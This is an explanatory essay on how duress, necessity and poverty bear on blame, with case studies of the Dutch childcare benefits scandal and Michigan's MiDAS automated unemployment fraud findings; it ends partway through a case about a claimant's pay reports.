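# Duress, Poverty and Necessity in Automated Judgments of Human Conduct

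## How duress, necessity and poverty affect blame

People sometimes break a rule because someone threatens them, because an emergency leaves no time, or because they have no money. Courts and moral philosophers have long accepted that such circumstances can reduce blame, but disagreed about how much. Software now flags benefit fraud, scores defendants, ranks workers and closes accounts, often before anyone has heard why people acted as they did.

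In an invented case, Ruth works part time and receives a housing benefit that shrinks as her earnings rise. Her partner controls the bank account. Each month she has to enter her earnings on the benefits office's website, and he stands behind her, names a figure below the true one and threatens to beat her if she types anything else. After a year the office's software compares her entries with tax records and finds a gap of several thousand pounds.

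Ruth acted under duress because another person's threat led her to do something she would not otherwise have done. Suppose instead that nobody threatened her, and that she claimed an emergency payment she knew she had no right to, because she could find no other way to buy insulin for her child. She could then plead necessity, which means breaking a rule to avoid a greater harm, usually one that arises from circumstances rather than a threat. The term "constrained choice" covers both, and means a choice made when threat, emergency, poverty or dependence left no reasonable alternative.

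These claims also differ in how they affect the verdict. A justification makes an act right or permitted even though it breaks a rule. The insulin payment may be justified, since most people would want a parent to do the same. An excuse leaves the act wrong but removes the actor's blame. Ruth misdirected public money when she typed the false figure, but she may deserve no blame for it. A mitigating circumstance reduces blame or penalty but leaves the person liable. A plain denial is different from all three. If the partner had filled in the form without Ruth's knowledge, she would need no excuse, because she would have told no lie.

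### What the defences require

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, has a section for each defence. Section 2.09 covers duress. A defendant must show that someone coerced her by using or threatening unlawful force against her or another person, and that a person of reasonable firmness in her situation could not have resisted. So it is not enough that Ruth gave way. She also loses the defence if she recklessly put herself in a situation where such threats were probable.

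The commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its version of the section explains that a coerced person still makes a conscious decision, so her act is legally voluntary, but she is excused because the criminal law should not condemn what most people would have done in her place. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) quotes the Code's drafters, who call it hypocritical to hold a defendant to a standard that judges could not say they would meet themselves.

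Section 3.02 covers necessity, under the name "choice of evils", and treats it as a justification. The defendant must believe that her act is necessary to avoid a harm to herself or someone else, and that harm must be greater than the one the law she breaks is meant to prevent. The justification is unavailable if another provision already deals with the situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it. The judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is greater, according to *Understanding Criminal Law*. The section is better known in law schools than in courts. According to Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity*, most American states and the federal government have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and the states that did enact one restricted it heavily.

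English law on duress is narrower than the Code. The leading case is *R v Hasan (Aytach)*, decided by the House of Lords in 2005. The defendant, a former driver for an escort agency, had forced his way into a house with a knife to rob a safe. He said that a violent drug dealer had threatened his family and sent an armed man with him to make sure he did it. The trial judge asked the jury whether he genuinely believed that his family would otherwise come to serious harm, whether a reasonable person of his age and background would have done the same, whether he could have avoided the crime without harm to his family, and whether he had voluntarily put himself where he knew that threats were likely. The jury convicted him. When the Crown later appealed on the law, Lord Bingham wrote that the threat must be one of death or serious injury, and that he would rather tighten the conditions of the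 defence than relax them.

Seven years later, in *Dao & Ors v R* (2012), the Court of Appeal applied that approach to three Vietnamese workers whom police had found inside a cannabis factory. One of them, Nguyen, said that a stranger had tricked her into going there and that her captors had threatened her with a knife and locked her in. Her lawyer argued that a threat of imprisonment alone should be enough for duress. The judges found the evidence against her overwhelming in any event, but gave a provisional view that a threat of imprisonment without a threat of death or serious injury should not be enough. Their main reason was the difficulty of disproving such claims. Once a defendant has raised some evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the claim may consist of little more than the defendant's word, expanded at trial. Anyone who proposes that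 an automated system should consider such claims has to address the same difficulty.

Ruth could probably argue duress under the Code, since a beating is unlawful force. Making a false statement does not in itself rule out the defence in England, where a 1971 appeal, available on the free judgments database BAILII, confirms that duress can excuse even perjury. The rest of the English test is harder for her to meet. In one appeal reported in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a digest for London defence lawyers, the judges doubted that the prospect of a punch in the face was a threat of serious injury. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), a threat of serious psychological injury does not count, and a defendant must reasonably expect the harm to follow at once or almost at once. A defendant with more time could go to the police, and Ruth had a month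 between one form and the next.

That last point will seem unreal to many people who have lived with a violent partner. The Centre for Women's Justice (2025), a legal charity, recommends a new defence for coerced offending, based partly on the accounts of seven women whom it believes the courts and police should have protected rather than punished. Seven chosen accounts cannot establish how common the problem is, but they illustrate how badly a test built around a single imminent threat fits abuse that goes on for years.

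### Why poverty usually fails as a defence

Duress requires a threat made by someone, so a shortage of money falls outside it almost by definition. Even when a threat creates the need for money, it must be directly linked to the crime. The Crown Prosecution Service cites *R v Cole* (1994), in which a loan shark threatened a man and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt. The man robbed several building societies to get the money. The Court of Appeal refused him the defence because the lender had demanded repayment but had never told him to commit a crime.

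Necessity looks more promising, since section 3.02 doesn't restrict where the harm comes from. But the act has to be necessary, and the claim will often fail because the person could have turned to a food bank, a benefit advance or a patient landlord. The harm avoided also has to outweigh the harm the law aims to prevent, which is difficult to argue when the harm avoided is an overdue electricity bill. Legislative intent may also rule out the claim. Legislators who set income limits for a benefit had people short of money in mind, and a court could easily conclude that they had already decided how much hardship should count.

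English courts also require a danger of death or serious injury for this defence, which they call "duress of circumstances", and the prosecutors' guidance treats it as an excuse, not a justification. In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), homeless families had moved into empty houses that belonged to the council. Lord Denning refused them a defence of necessity because he thought that if homelessness excused trespass, no one's house would be safe, and hunger would soon excuse theft. A starving person who takes food might still meet the American test, but most people who are behind with the rent would not.

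A judge can still adjust the sentence when the strict conditions of duress are not met, as Lord Bingham noted in *Hasan*. The Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines for courts in England and Wales, has a *benefit fraud* guideline that places people who were coerced, intimidated or exploited into the offence in the lowest band of culpability. The Council's *M18 Deprived* (2024), a factor in force since April 2024, lists poverty, insecure housing and domestic abuse among the disadvantages that may bear on an offender's responsibility.

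A worked example in the Sentencing Council's *Fraud Offences*, under the 2014 guideline, shows how much an offender's circumstances can affect the sentence. Two mothers, S and T, each take £30,000 in benefits over two years and plead guilty. The starting point for both is 36 weeks in custody. S had inherited £150,000 and spent money on clothes, holidays and gifts. T had taken a part-time job without declaring it, lived modestly and was paying off rent arrears from when an abusive former partner lived with her. She could also have lawfully claimed £20,000 in other benefits. S's sentence stays at 36 weeks, perhaps suspended, while T probably receives a community order instead. The Council notes, however, that a court might well not consider T's hardship "exceptional", and her lower sentence also rests on other factors.

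Mitigation lowers the penalty, but T still owes the money. According to the Sentencing Council's public guide *Benefit fraud*, people who commit benefit fraud have to repay what they were overpaid. Even a complete defence may not cancel a debt, since a justification under the Model Penal Code does not affect civil claims. This matters for automated decisions because many of them concern debts, payments and accounts, with no criminal court involved.

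### Coercion, fair opportunity and deprivation

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) offers an explanation of why a threat excuses when poverty does not. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it leaves her no reasonable alternative and is wrong to make. To threaten someone is to propose making her worse off than she has a right to be. The proposal Ruth's partner made meets both conditions. A surgeon who tells a patient that he will die without an amputation also leaves him no reasonable alternative, but wrongs nobody by saying so, and the patient's consent is valid. The amount of pressure a person felt is therefore not enough to establish coercion, and someone also has to judge what the parties owed each other.

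Poverty normally fails Wertheimer's second condition, because no one has made a wrongful proposal. H. L. A. Hart's *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) focuses instead on the person under pressure. Hart held that punishment is fair only if the offender had, when he acted, the normal physical and mental capacities to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them. These conditions give people control over their lives by letting them choose to avoid penalties. Duress excuses on this view because the threatened person had the capacity to obey but no fair opportunity. The source of the obstacle matters much less, so severe deprivation could also excuse.

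In a 1985 article, Richard Delgado explored a criminal defence based on a "rotten social background", a phrase from a Washington murder trial. The defence lawyer had argued that a childhood of poverty and neglect had left his client, who had shot at a group of white Marines after a racial insult, unable to control his rage. The judge told the jury to disregard the argument, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 1973, with Judge David Bazelon dissenting. Delgado gathered research that linked extreme poverty, violence and racism with crime, and sketched several forms the defence could take. It could rest on uncontrollable rage, on a general inability to control one's conduct, or on such isolation from the wider society that a person never absorbed its norms.

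Stephen Morse, a lawyer and psychologist, answered Bazelon in 1976 and returned to the subject in *Deprivation and Desert* (2000). His central reply is that a cause is not an excuse. Every act has causes, whether the person grew up rich or poor, and if causes excused, nobody would be responsible for anything. People are excused because they lack the capacity for rational choice, or because they faced a choice so hard that no one could fairly expect them to resist. Most people who grow up in severe poverty have that capacity, and most of them obey the law. Where deprivation has destroyed it, the existing excuses apply. Morse also thought it demeaning to treat poor people as a class as less than responsible.

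Morse seems right about causes. His argument from law-abiding neighbours is weaker, because it shows only that people can resist the pressure, and Hart required that they have a *fair* opportunity to do so. Obedience may be possible for everyone and still be far harder for some people than for others. Morse granted in 1976 that surroundings make some lawful choices harder, and he later proposed a partial excuse for people whose rationality was substantially diminished, whatever the reason. A partial excuse fits the facts better than acquittal, and it changes the question from whether deprivation counts to how much weight it should get. Automated systems contain such weights, whether or not anybody chose them with blame in mind.

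### Rules, learned models and predictions

An automated system here means software that makes a decision about a person or produces a flag or score used to make one. Some of these systems apply fixed rules, such as stopping a claim whenever declared earnings fall more than £100 below the tax record. Ruth's reason affects the result only if a programmer wrote a condition for it.

To build a learned model, developers collect past claims, each with a label such as "fraud" or "no fraud". They then run a procedure that adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model gives each new claim a score. It can ignore coercion even if no one decided that coercion was irrelevant. If investigators labelled coerced claimants as fraudsters, the model will reproduce their labels. A model that reads free text can take in a reason that no programmer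 foresaw, provided the text includes it.

Both designs are limited by what is on record about a person. In the sentencing example, the record holds only the sum and the duration, which are the same for S and T, so any procedure with no random element must give them the same result. Even a more sophisticated procedure would need a fuller record to tell them apart.

The purpose of the calculation also matters. An official judging Ruth's conduct last year has to know why she typed the false figure, but a statistician predicting whether she will do it again next year needs to know only how often people with similar records do. A risk score is a prediction of how likely a future event is, such as a missed hearing or a new arrest. Ruth's reason affects her score only so far as it changes how often the event happens, and the threat that makes her less to blame may raise the score. This makes fraud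 flags easy to misread. A flag typically estimates the chance that an investigator would find something wrong with a claim. An official who stops the payments because of the flag alone is treating that estimate as a finding of guilt.

### Four questions for any system

Some rules make no allowance for the reasons behind a person's conduct. If the law makes the overpayment recoverable whatever the cause, better software cannot help Ruth, and the fault lies with the legislature. Other laws contain a hardship clause, which lets an official depart from a rule when applying it would be unreasonably harsh. The Model Penal Code has a similar provision in section 2.12, which requires a court to dismiss a charge if the case presents extenuating circumstances that the legislature cannot have had in mind. The judge must then give written reasons.

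An automated system can take a person's reason for offending into account only if that reason is recorded. A form with boxes only for earnings and rent has nowhere to record a threat, and even where there is a place, people may leave it blank. Research in the Sentencing Academy's *Coercive control as mitigation at sentencing* (2025) found that 57 per cent of women prisoners in England and Wales have suffered domestic abuse. This is probably an underestimate, because women fear losing their children, being disbelieved or seeming to make excuses. The Sentencing Council's *Annex A* therefore directs judges to watch for coercion that an offender finds hard to put into words, and to request a probation officer's report where appropriate. The Sentencing Academy found no research on how well probation officers recognise coercive control, so it is not known whether this works. Lawyers can also keep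 a reason from being heard. In a case summarised in Crimeline's *Lurdita Baniulyte* (2025), defence counsel never told a trafficking victim that she could use a statutory defence for victims of modern slavery, although it could have succeeded even where duress failed. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions.

A system can receive a person's reason without letting it affect the result. An office may store Ruth's letter as an attachment that no calculation uses, or a model may give the word "threat" a weight that reflects how often it appeared in old fraud files. Under the sentencing guidelines, a reader can at least see that T's circumstances reduced her sentence from custody to a community order, and can argue that they should have counted for more.

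Human review means that a person with the authority to change an automated result examines it. An employee who can see Ruth's flag but can't remove it isn't providing human review, nor is one who can remove it but can't see her explanation. Timing matters as much as authority, because a correction two years later comes too late to help someone pay last month's rent. Even when there is a formal review process, reviewers may in practice confirm whatever the software produced. Whether people should have a legal right to a human decision is a separate question.

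## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. Until late 2019, parents who could not show that they had paid a year's childcare bill in full usually had to repay that year's entire allowance. This and related practices harmed tens of thousands of families and led the cabinet to resign in January 2021, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority had also used a machine-learning model, with citizenship among its inputs, to pick out applications for checking, so the common description of the affair as a case of harm by algorithm is partly right. But the size of the debts came from a rule that officials had adopted in 2009 and judges had approved by the end of 2012, before the model came into use.

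### How a small shortfall became a full repayment

The tax office (strictly, the Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration) pays the allowance in advance and works out the final amount after the year has ended. The allowance covers a larger share of childcare costs for families with lower incomes, ranging from a third for high earners to as much as 96 per cent for low earners, according to Amnesty International. Parents pay the rest, which is called the own contribution. In the early years the tax office could check claims only after paying them, sometimes up to five years later, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry committee.

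When the tax office checked a claim, parents who used a childminder had to produce a signed contract stating the hourly rate, the hours and the duration, along with proof that they had paid the full bill. If a signature was missing, or if they had not paid all of their own contribution, the tax office held that they had no right to any allowance for that year and reclaimed every advance, even though the parents had already spent the money on childcare. This became known as the "all-or-nothing" approach.

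Appeals ended at the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. Its judges later reviewed their own record in the Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep juridische reflectie* (2021). In one case, the tax office had awarded a parent advances of €25,324 for 2008 and €30,747 for 2009. He could not show that he had paid his own contribution for either year, and he paid it in 2013. That July, the court ruled that the payment came too late to count and that the tax office could reduce his benefit for both years to zero. He therefore owed the full €56,071. If the advances covered 90 per cent of the childcare bill, his own contribution was about €6,200, a ninth of that debt.

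People in debt to the tax office could ask for a personal payment plan, with instalments based on what they could afford. The payments ended after two years, though for another three the office could deduct the remaining debt from their benefits and tax refunds. The office refused such a plan to anyone whose debt it attributed to "intent or gross negligence". Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €2,336 a month on a debt of €56,071. If they fell behind, the office could seize their car or force the sale of their home. The label could also exclude them from debt counselling.

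To apply this label properly, an official had to judge blame and distinguish a parent who invented the childcare from one who fell behind after losing a job. In practice, the tax office used the label to reject about two-thirds of all requests for a personal plan, in many cases without a second official reviewing the decision. A common reason was that the parent had been late to report that the childcare had stopped. Menno Snel, state secretary for finance from 2017 to 2019, testified that parents counted as malicious if they had not paid their own contribution in full and should have known it.

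A memo from February 2016 went further and proposed labelling everyone who had to repay more than €3,000, without verification, so that the office could quickly clear 7,000 requests. Amnesty International describes this as what the office did in practice, but the parliamentary committee could not establish what happened to the proposal.

Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. The government later checked a random sample and concluded that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by its current criteria. That figure includes files with no proper record of the reason and cases where nobody had told the parent the grounds, so it doesn't show that 94 per cent of the parents were blameless. But it suggests that officials seldom made the judgment that the label required, or at least seldom wrote it down.

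### The risk classification model

In the spring of 2013, Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits using false addresses. Ministers promised tougher checks. The tax office received €25 million for extra monitoring and had to earn that sum back every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. It also adopted the risk classification model in 2013.

Amnesty International's description of the model relies mainly on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. Developers built the model from past applications that the tax office had classed as correct or incorrect. It used several dozen weighted indicators. An application received points for each indicator it met, and the total was its risk score. The more an application resembled those previously classed as incorrect, the higher its score. The tax office approved low-scoring applications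 automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for manual review.

When the model selected an application, payments were suspended immediately. The official who reviewed the case did not know why the score was high, but could ask the parents for more evidence and label them fraudsters for any error, however small. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. Human review was therefore a formality, because the official could not assess the reasons for the score and the parents had no specific allegation to rebut.

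The tax office described the model as a tool for finding inaccurate applications. Amnesty International calls it fraud monitoring, because in policy documents from 2016 the tax office treated such supervision as a way to catch both errors and abuse early. Both descriptions seem fair, and much of the damage came from combining the two purposes, because officials looking for fraudsters received a list of people likely to have made mistakes.

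One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it received higher scores. The Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. That is a weak defence, since a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality even if the model treats all foreigners alike. Officials also singled out nationalities without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

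Once the model had selected a family, income affected how much that family could lose. On a childcare bill of €10,000, a low-income family on the highest benefit rate received €9,600, while a high-income family on the lowest rate received €3,330. The same missing signature therefore cost the poorer family almost three times as much. It was also less likely to have savings to repay the debt.

### The law, the tax office and the judges

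The legislature could have prevented much of this in 2004. The Council of State, as adviser, recommended a hardship clause for the bill that became the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the tax office had so many benefits to pay that it should operate like a machine, and that exceptions would get in the way. The House of Representatives considered adding a clause but did not pursue it. Section 26 of the act made parents liable for the full amount of any recovery.

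However, the act did not prescribe the all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the tax office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set an allowance at zero when a parent had not paid their own contribution. He answered that it could reduce the allowance instead and that it should assess each case on its merits. He called the strict reading merely "arguable". The tax office chose the strict reading anyway because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and later extended it to administrative errors.

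It was just as indiscriminate in choosing whom to pursue. In 2013 it set up a team to tackle the organisers of large-scale fraud, including dishonest childcare agencies. When the team suspected an agency, officials could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it before looking at any of them individually. Managers spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80 per cent of the parents were in the wrong, but they had no figures to support this. In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but officials still treated its customers as suspects.

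The courts then removed whatever discretion the tax office might have had. In December 2012 the Council of State heard the appeal of a father who owed his childminder €9,275 under their contract and had paid €7,276. He said the childminder had agreed to waive the parental contribution as a gift, and he asked for at least the allowance on the amount he could prove he had paid. The judges upheld the tax office's decision to set his allowance at zero without addressing that request, as the Council now acknowledges. From 2009 to 2020 the Council decided about 1,600 childcare allowance cases, and in about 1,000 of them the tax office had set the allowance at zero. It normally scheduled 30 minutes for a hearing before a single judge.

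Parents told the judges about their circumstances. In 2013 a woman argued that the repayment had caused her serious financial hardship, and the court answered that the tax office had no power to waive a debt. Parents who gave a good reason for paying late, such as payment difficulties, could in theory qualify for an exception but rarely won. In February 2014 a parent said he had been the victim of a fraudulent childminding agency, and the judges replied that he still had to prove his costs. In June 2016 the court held expressly that personal circumstances could not lead the tax office to waive recovery.

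Professor Marseille, a legal scholar who testified to the parliamentary committee, put only part of the blame on the law. He agreed that section 26 was strict as written. But he thought the judges had misread the Childcare Act when they held that parents who had paid only part of their childcare bill had no right to any allowance, and he accused them of wilfully adopting a position of helplessness. If he is right, the missing hardship clause explains why nobody could soften a debt once it existed, but officials and judges made the debts so large. If parents had been granted an allowance in proportion to what they had paid, most debts would have been small, even under a strict duty to recover everything owed.

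### The rulings of October 2019

The Council of State relaxed its position somewhat in April 2019, in the case of a family that had paid €11,775.56 of an €11,891 childcare bill for 2013. The tax office had set the family's allowance for the whole year at zero over the missing €115.44. The state secretary told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, that the gap was between €115 and €215, depending on which statements one used. The court held that because the difference was so small and the family had made regular monthly payments, the tax office could not claim that they had failed to pay. It treated this as a question of evidence, so the all-or-nothing rule remained in place for larger gaps.

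On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two judgments. One held that parents who have paid part of their childcare costs can be entitled to part of the allowance. The tax office had defended the rule as a deterrent. It argued that parents would gamble on not being checked if they only had to repay the excess when they overstated their costs. The judges agreed that prevention mattered but not that it justified taking away the entire allowance. The tax office could also impose penalties and reserve them for people who had exaggerated on purpose, whereas the old rule punished honest parents just as heavily.

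A government decree of 20 December 2019, the Staatscourant's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), illustrates the new calculation. A childcare organisation charges a parent €10,000 for the year. She receives €9,000 in advances but pays only €9,500 of the bill. The tax office now applies the same 90 per cent rate to the €9,500 she paid, which gives an allowance of €8,550, so she repays €450. Under the old rule she would have had to repay €9,000.

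The other judgment, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) published with a commentary, concerned a mother of five on a minimum income. In August 2011 the tax office reclaimed €34,566 from her for 2010 because she had not answered its repeated requests for information about her costs. She said that two people at a childminding agency had applied in her name and received the money in the agency's bank account. A criminal court had convicted them of offences connected with false applications, including hers. The tax office replied that applicants are responsible for their applications, regardless of who fills them in or which account receives the money. It rejected her objection in March 2017, more than five years after the original decision.

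The judges now read section 26 differently. They reasoned that it obliges the parent to pay but does not oblige the tax office to demand the full amount. The office therefore has discretion, and under the General Administrative Law Act it must weigh the interests of the people affected and avoid disproportionate consequences. In special circumstances it can reduce or waive a debt. The court found it disproportionate to reclaim everything from a woman who was herself a victim of the crime and had never received the money. It gave the tax office 26 weeks to make a new decision, rather than cancelling the debt.

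The proportional calculation reduces the debt of anyone who has paid part of the bill, whatever the reason the rest is unpaid, while under the new reading of section 26 that reason can count. Ruth, the invented claimant whose violent partner dictated her false earnings, would need the new reading, because she did receive too much money. Her case would be harder than that of the mother of five if the overpayments had gone into her household's account. She would also have to prove the threats without a criminal conviction as evidence.

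### Inquiries and compensation

The parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the legislature for inflexible laws without a hardship clause and the tax office for treating the allowance as a mass process. It also blamed the administrative courts, which it said had applied the law more ruthlessly than the text required. Its terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, so its findings cannot establish how much harm the model did. A second parliamentary inquiry, into wider anti-fraud policy and public services, reported in February 2024. It also found failures by the legislature, the administration and the courts, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

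Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits act in 2020, sixteen years after the Council of State had recommended one. General administrative law has proved harder to change, and its duty to avoid disproportionate consequences still does not apply where a statute leaves officials no choice. Drahmann and Jongkind (2021) point out that the Childcare Act contains other provisions that leave no choice, and that the House of Representatives passed a motion asking that courts be able to test them against the principles of good administration. In the case they discuss, the court would not do so without legislation. The government later drafted amendments to the General Administrative Law Act to widen this kind of review.

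Compensation began with the CAF 11 parents. In November 2019 an advisory committee found "institutional bias" in their case, because officials had assumed fraud from the start merely because of the agency the parents used. It proposed paying them roughly 125 per cent of the allowance they had lost, plus €500 for every six months since the first correction. A family that had lost €20,000 five years earlier would receive about €30,000. By Christmas Eve, 280 of the 287 parents had been paid.

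In Toeslagen's *Hardship scheme*, the tax office describes a separate arrangement for parents who had made small mistakes and had to repay at least €1,500 in a year because of the strict rules. Since December 2020 these parents have been eligible for the more generous compensation scheme, which returns the allowance they were entitled to and adds damages and interest. The tax office still distinguishes them from victims of biased treatment. In its view, they did owe part of the money, so it compensates them only for the part it should not have reclaimed.

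Also in December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received that sum or more. Some of the others could expect to wait for years, because the tax office investigated each benefit year separately, the authorities involved cooperated poorly, and politicians kept changing their demands. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no redress for the discrimination itself.

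### Would an accurate model have spared these families?

The dates count against the claim that an algorithm caused the scandal. The parent who owed €56,071 had received his allowance for 2008 and 2009. The mother of five had received hers for 2010, and the tax office reclaimed it in 2011, two years before it adopted the risk-scoring model. The parents in CAF 11 came under suspicion because a team of officials was investigating their childcare agency. None of these debts depended on a risk score. Amnesty International, the model's most prominent critic, calls it a small but important part of the affair.

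The model still did harm of its own. It made people without Dutch citizenship more likely to face a suspension and a hostile check, and it gave officials no reasons that a parent could dispute. Anyone who was entitled to the allowance but lost months of payments because of a high score has good grounds to blame the people who designed and used the model. If a family's papers contained a real mistake, the model may explain why officials found it, but not why the family lost a year's allowance over it.

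An invented example shows what better predictions would have changed. Suppose 1,000 parents apply, 50 of the applications contain a fault, and 5 of those 50 are deliberate fraud. A mediocre model selects 100 applications, of which 30 are faulty. Seventy parents go through a needless check, and 30 lose a year's allowance. A perfect model selects only the 50 faulty applications and spares the 70 parents, some of whom might have lost their allowance because an official was determined to find something wrong. But under the all-or-nothing rule, the number of parents who lose everything because of a real fault rises from 30 to 50, and 45 of them never meant to cheat. With the proportional calculation, most of those 45 would owe a modest sum.

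A model that could pick out only the 5 fraudsters would have done far more good, provided officials left everyone else alone. The tax office could not have built one from the examples it used, because they recorded only whether an application was correct. An application can be wrong because the parent lied, lost a job or trusted a dishonest agency. The mother of five's application was false, so an accurate model would have flagged it. It took a criminal trial to establish who was to blame, and even after the convictions the tax office kept demanding the money from her.

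## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

The Dutch tax office's records did not show why an application was wrong. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did ask people for their reasons, but its software treated some of the answers as proof of fraud. The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70 per cent of them. Most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

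MiDAS cost $47 million and applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), the state's technology department said the system was designed to operate without human intervention.

### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

A person in Michigan can work part time and still receive some unemployment benefits, but must report their earnings for each week. Employers separately report the wages they pay. MiDAS compared the two sets of figures and sent the claimant a questionnaire if they differed. It also sent one when staff opened a case because a former employer disputed the claim, for instance by saying the worker had quit.

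The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the next steps in its ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit that five claimants brought against the agency's contractors and officials. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. MiDAS then issued two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant. The other accused the claimant of deception but did not explain why the agency thought it was intentional.

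The notices came with a list of overpayments and a penalty of twice the amount overpaid, or four times if that amount was $500 or more. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for the money with interest, and if she did not pay, it had the state and federal tax authorities intercept her tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

A claimant's failure to answer the agency is weak evidence that she lied. Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, almost a year after her last payment, and in May 2015 it found that she had committed fraud because she had not replied. It demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and neglected its letters because she was no longer seeking benefits. That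 was careless, but not evidence that she had lied in 2013. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and the agency's letters went to her old address. She accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

Defaults like these probably made up most of the findings. Michigan's Auditor General counted 60,324 findings of intentional misrepresentation between October 2013 and March 2015 and examined 60 of them. In 46 of the 60, the claimant had not answered the agency's request for information, according to extracts from the audit in Gerdes (2016), *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, a conference paper for lawyers. Those 46 findings concerned 22 people, whose penalties averaged about $8,400.

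Having an employee decide the case made little difference. When the contractors argued that staff had handled most of the five claimants' files, the judge replied that staff applied the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant had not responded. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended a better arrangement, in which the software would propose a decision and an examiner could override it with a manager's approval. But CSG also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because it seemed too punitive. That reluctance was one of the few ways a claimant's circumstances could have affected the result.

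### "I needed the money"

Claimants who did reply answered a new questionnaire, Form 1713, which had replaced the agency's old one. CSG had suggested removing some of the answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as one about mistakes, but it had also advised the agency to tell claimants what they were accused of and how much they might owe. The new form gave no facts about the accusation and did not warn that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. It offered multiple-choice answers that MiDAS could easily process.

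The Auditor General's April 2016 report, as Gerdes quotes it, describes two questions put to claimants. The first, a yes-or-no question, asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits she was not entitled to. The second asked why she had thought she was entitled to benefits, and offered seven reasons besides "other". Answering "yes" to the first question led to a finding of fraud. So did answering "no" and then choosing one of three particular reasons, including that she needed the money. The auditors considered that a "no" followed by one of these reasons might not be enough to support the finding.

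The federal court record confirms that MiDAS found intentional fraud whenever a claimant chose certain options, even if she had denied giving false information on purpose, and that it was not programmed to determine whether she had meant to mislead anyone. Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* cites court records and legislative testimony as evidence that choosing "I needed the money" could still lead to an accusation of fraud in March 2020, after the automatic findings had stopped.

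Need is evidence of a motive to cheat. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so the claimant must know that her statement is false and mean the agency to believe it. In the bankruptcy cases Gerdes discusses, where the agency tried to stop people from escaping these debts, a creditor must prove an actual intent to mislead. Negligence is not enough, and one appeals court held that a "dumb but honest" debtor does not meet the test.

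Suppose 1,000 claimants have mismatched wages, and 200 of them lied while 800 made a mistake. If 70 per cent of each group say they needed the money, 140 liars and 560 honest people give that answer. Liars make up 20 per cent of those who give it, the same share as among all 1,000 claimants. The answer would be evidence of lying only if liars gave it more often than honest people did, but nearly everyone who has lost a job needs money.

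A claimant who chose need as her reason on Form 1713 because she believed that benefits are for people who need money misunderstood the law but did not deceive anyone. Need is not a legal ground for unemployment benefit, so the agency could argue that she may have been admitting she had no better reason. That argument would have some force if she had written it unprompted in a letter, but the form asked why she *thought* she was entitled, and she chose from a list of answers that someone else had written.

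Need can also reduce blame, as it may have done for T, the mother in the English sentencing example, but that question arises only after someone has established that the person knowingly did wrong. MiDAS used need to establish the wrongdoing itself. It also made no allowance for a real excuse. Ruth, whose partner threatened to beat her unless she typed a false figure, would honestly have had to answer "yes" to the first question, and no answer she chose afterwards could have prevented a finding of fraud.

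### A worker who divided her pay by two

Theresa Martin worked part-time while collecting benefits in 2013. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the figures did not match, according to Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016).

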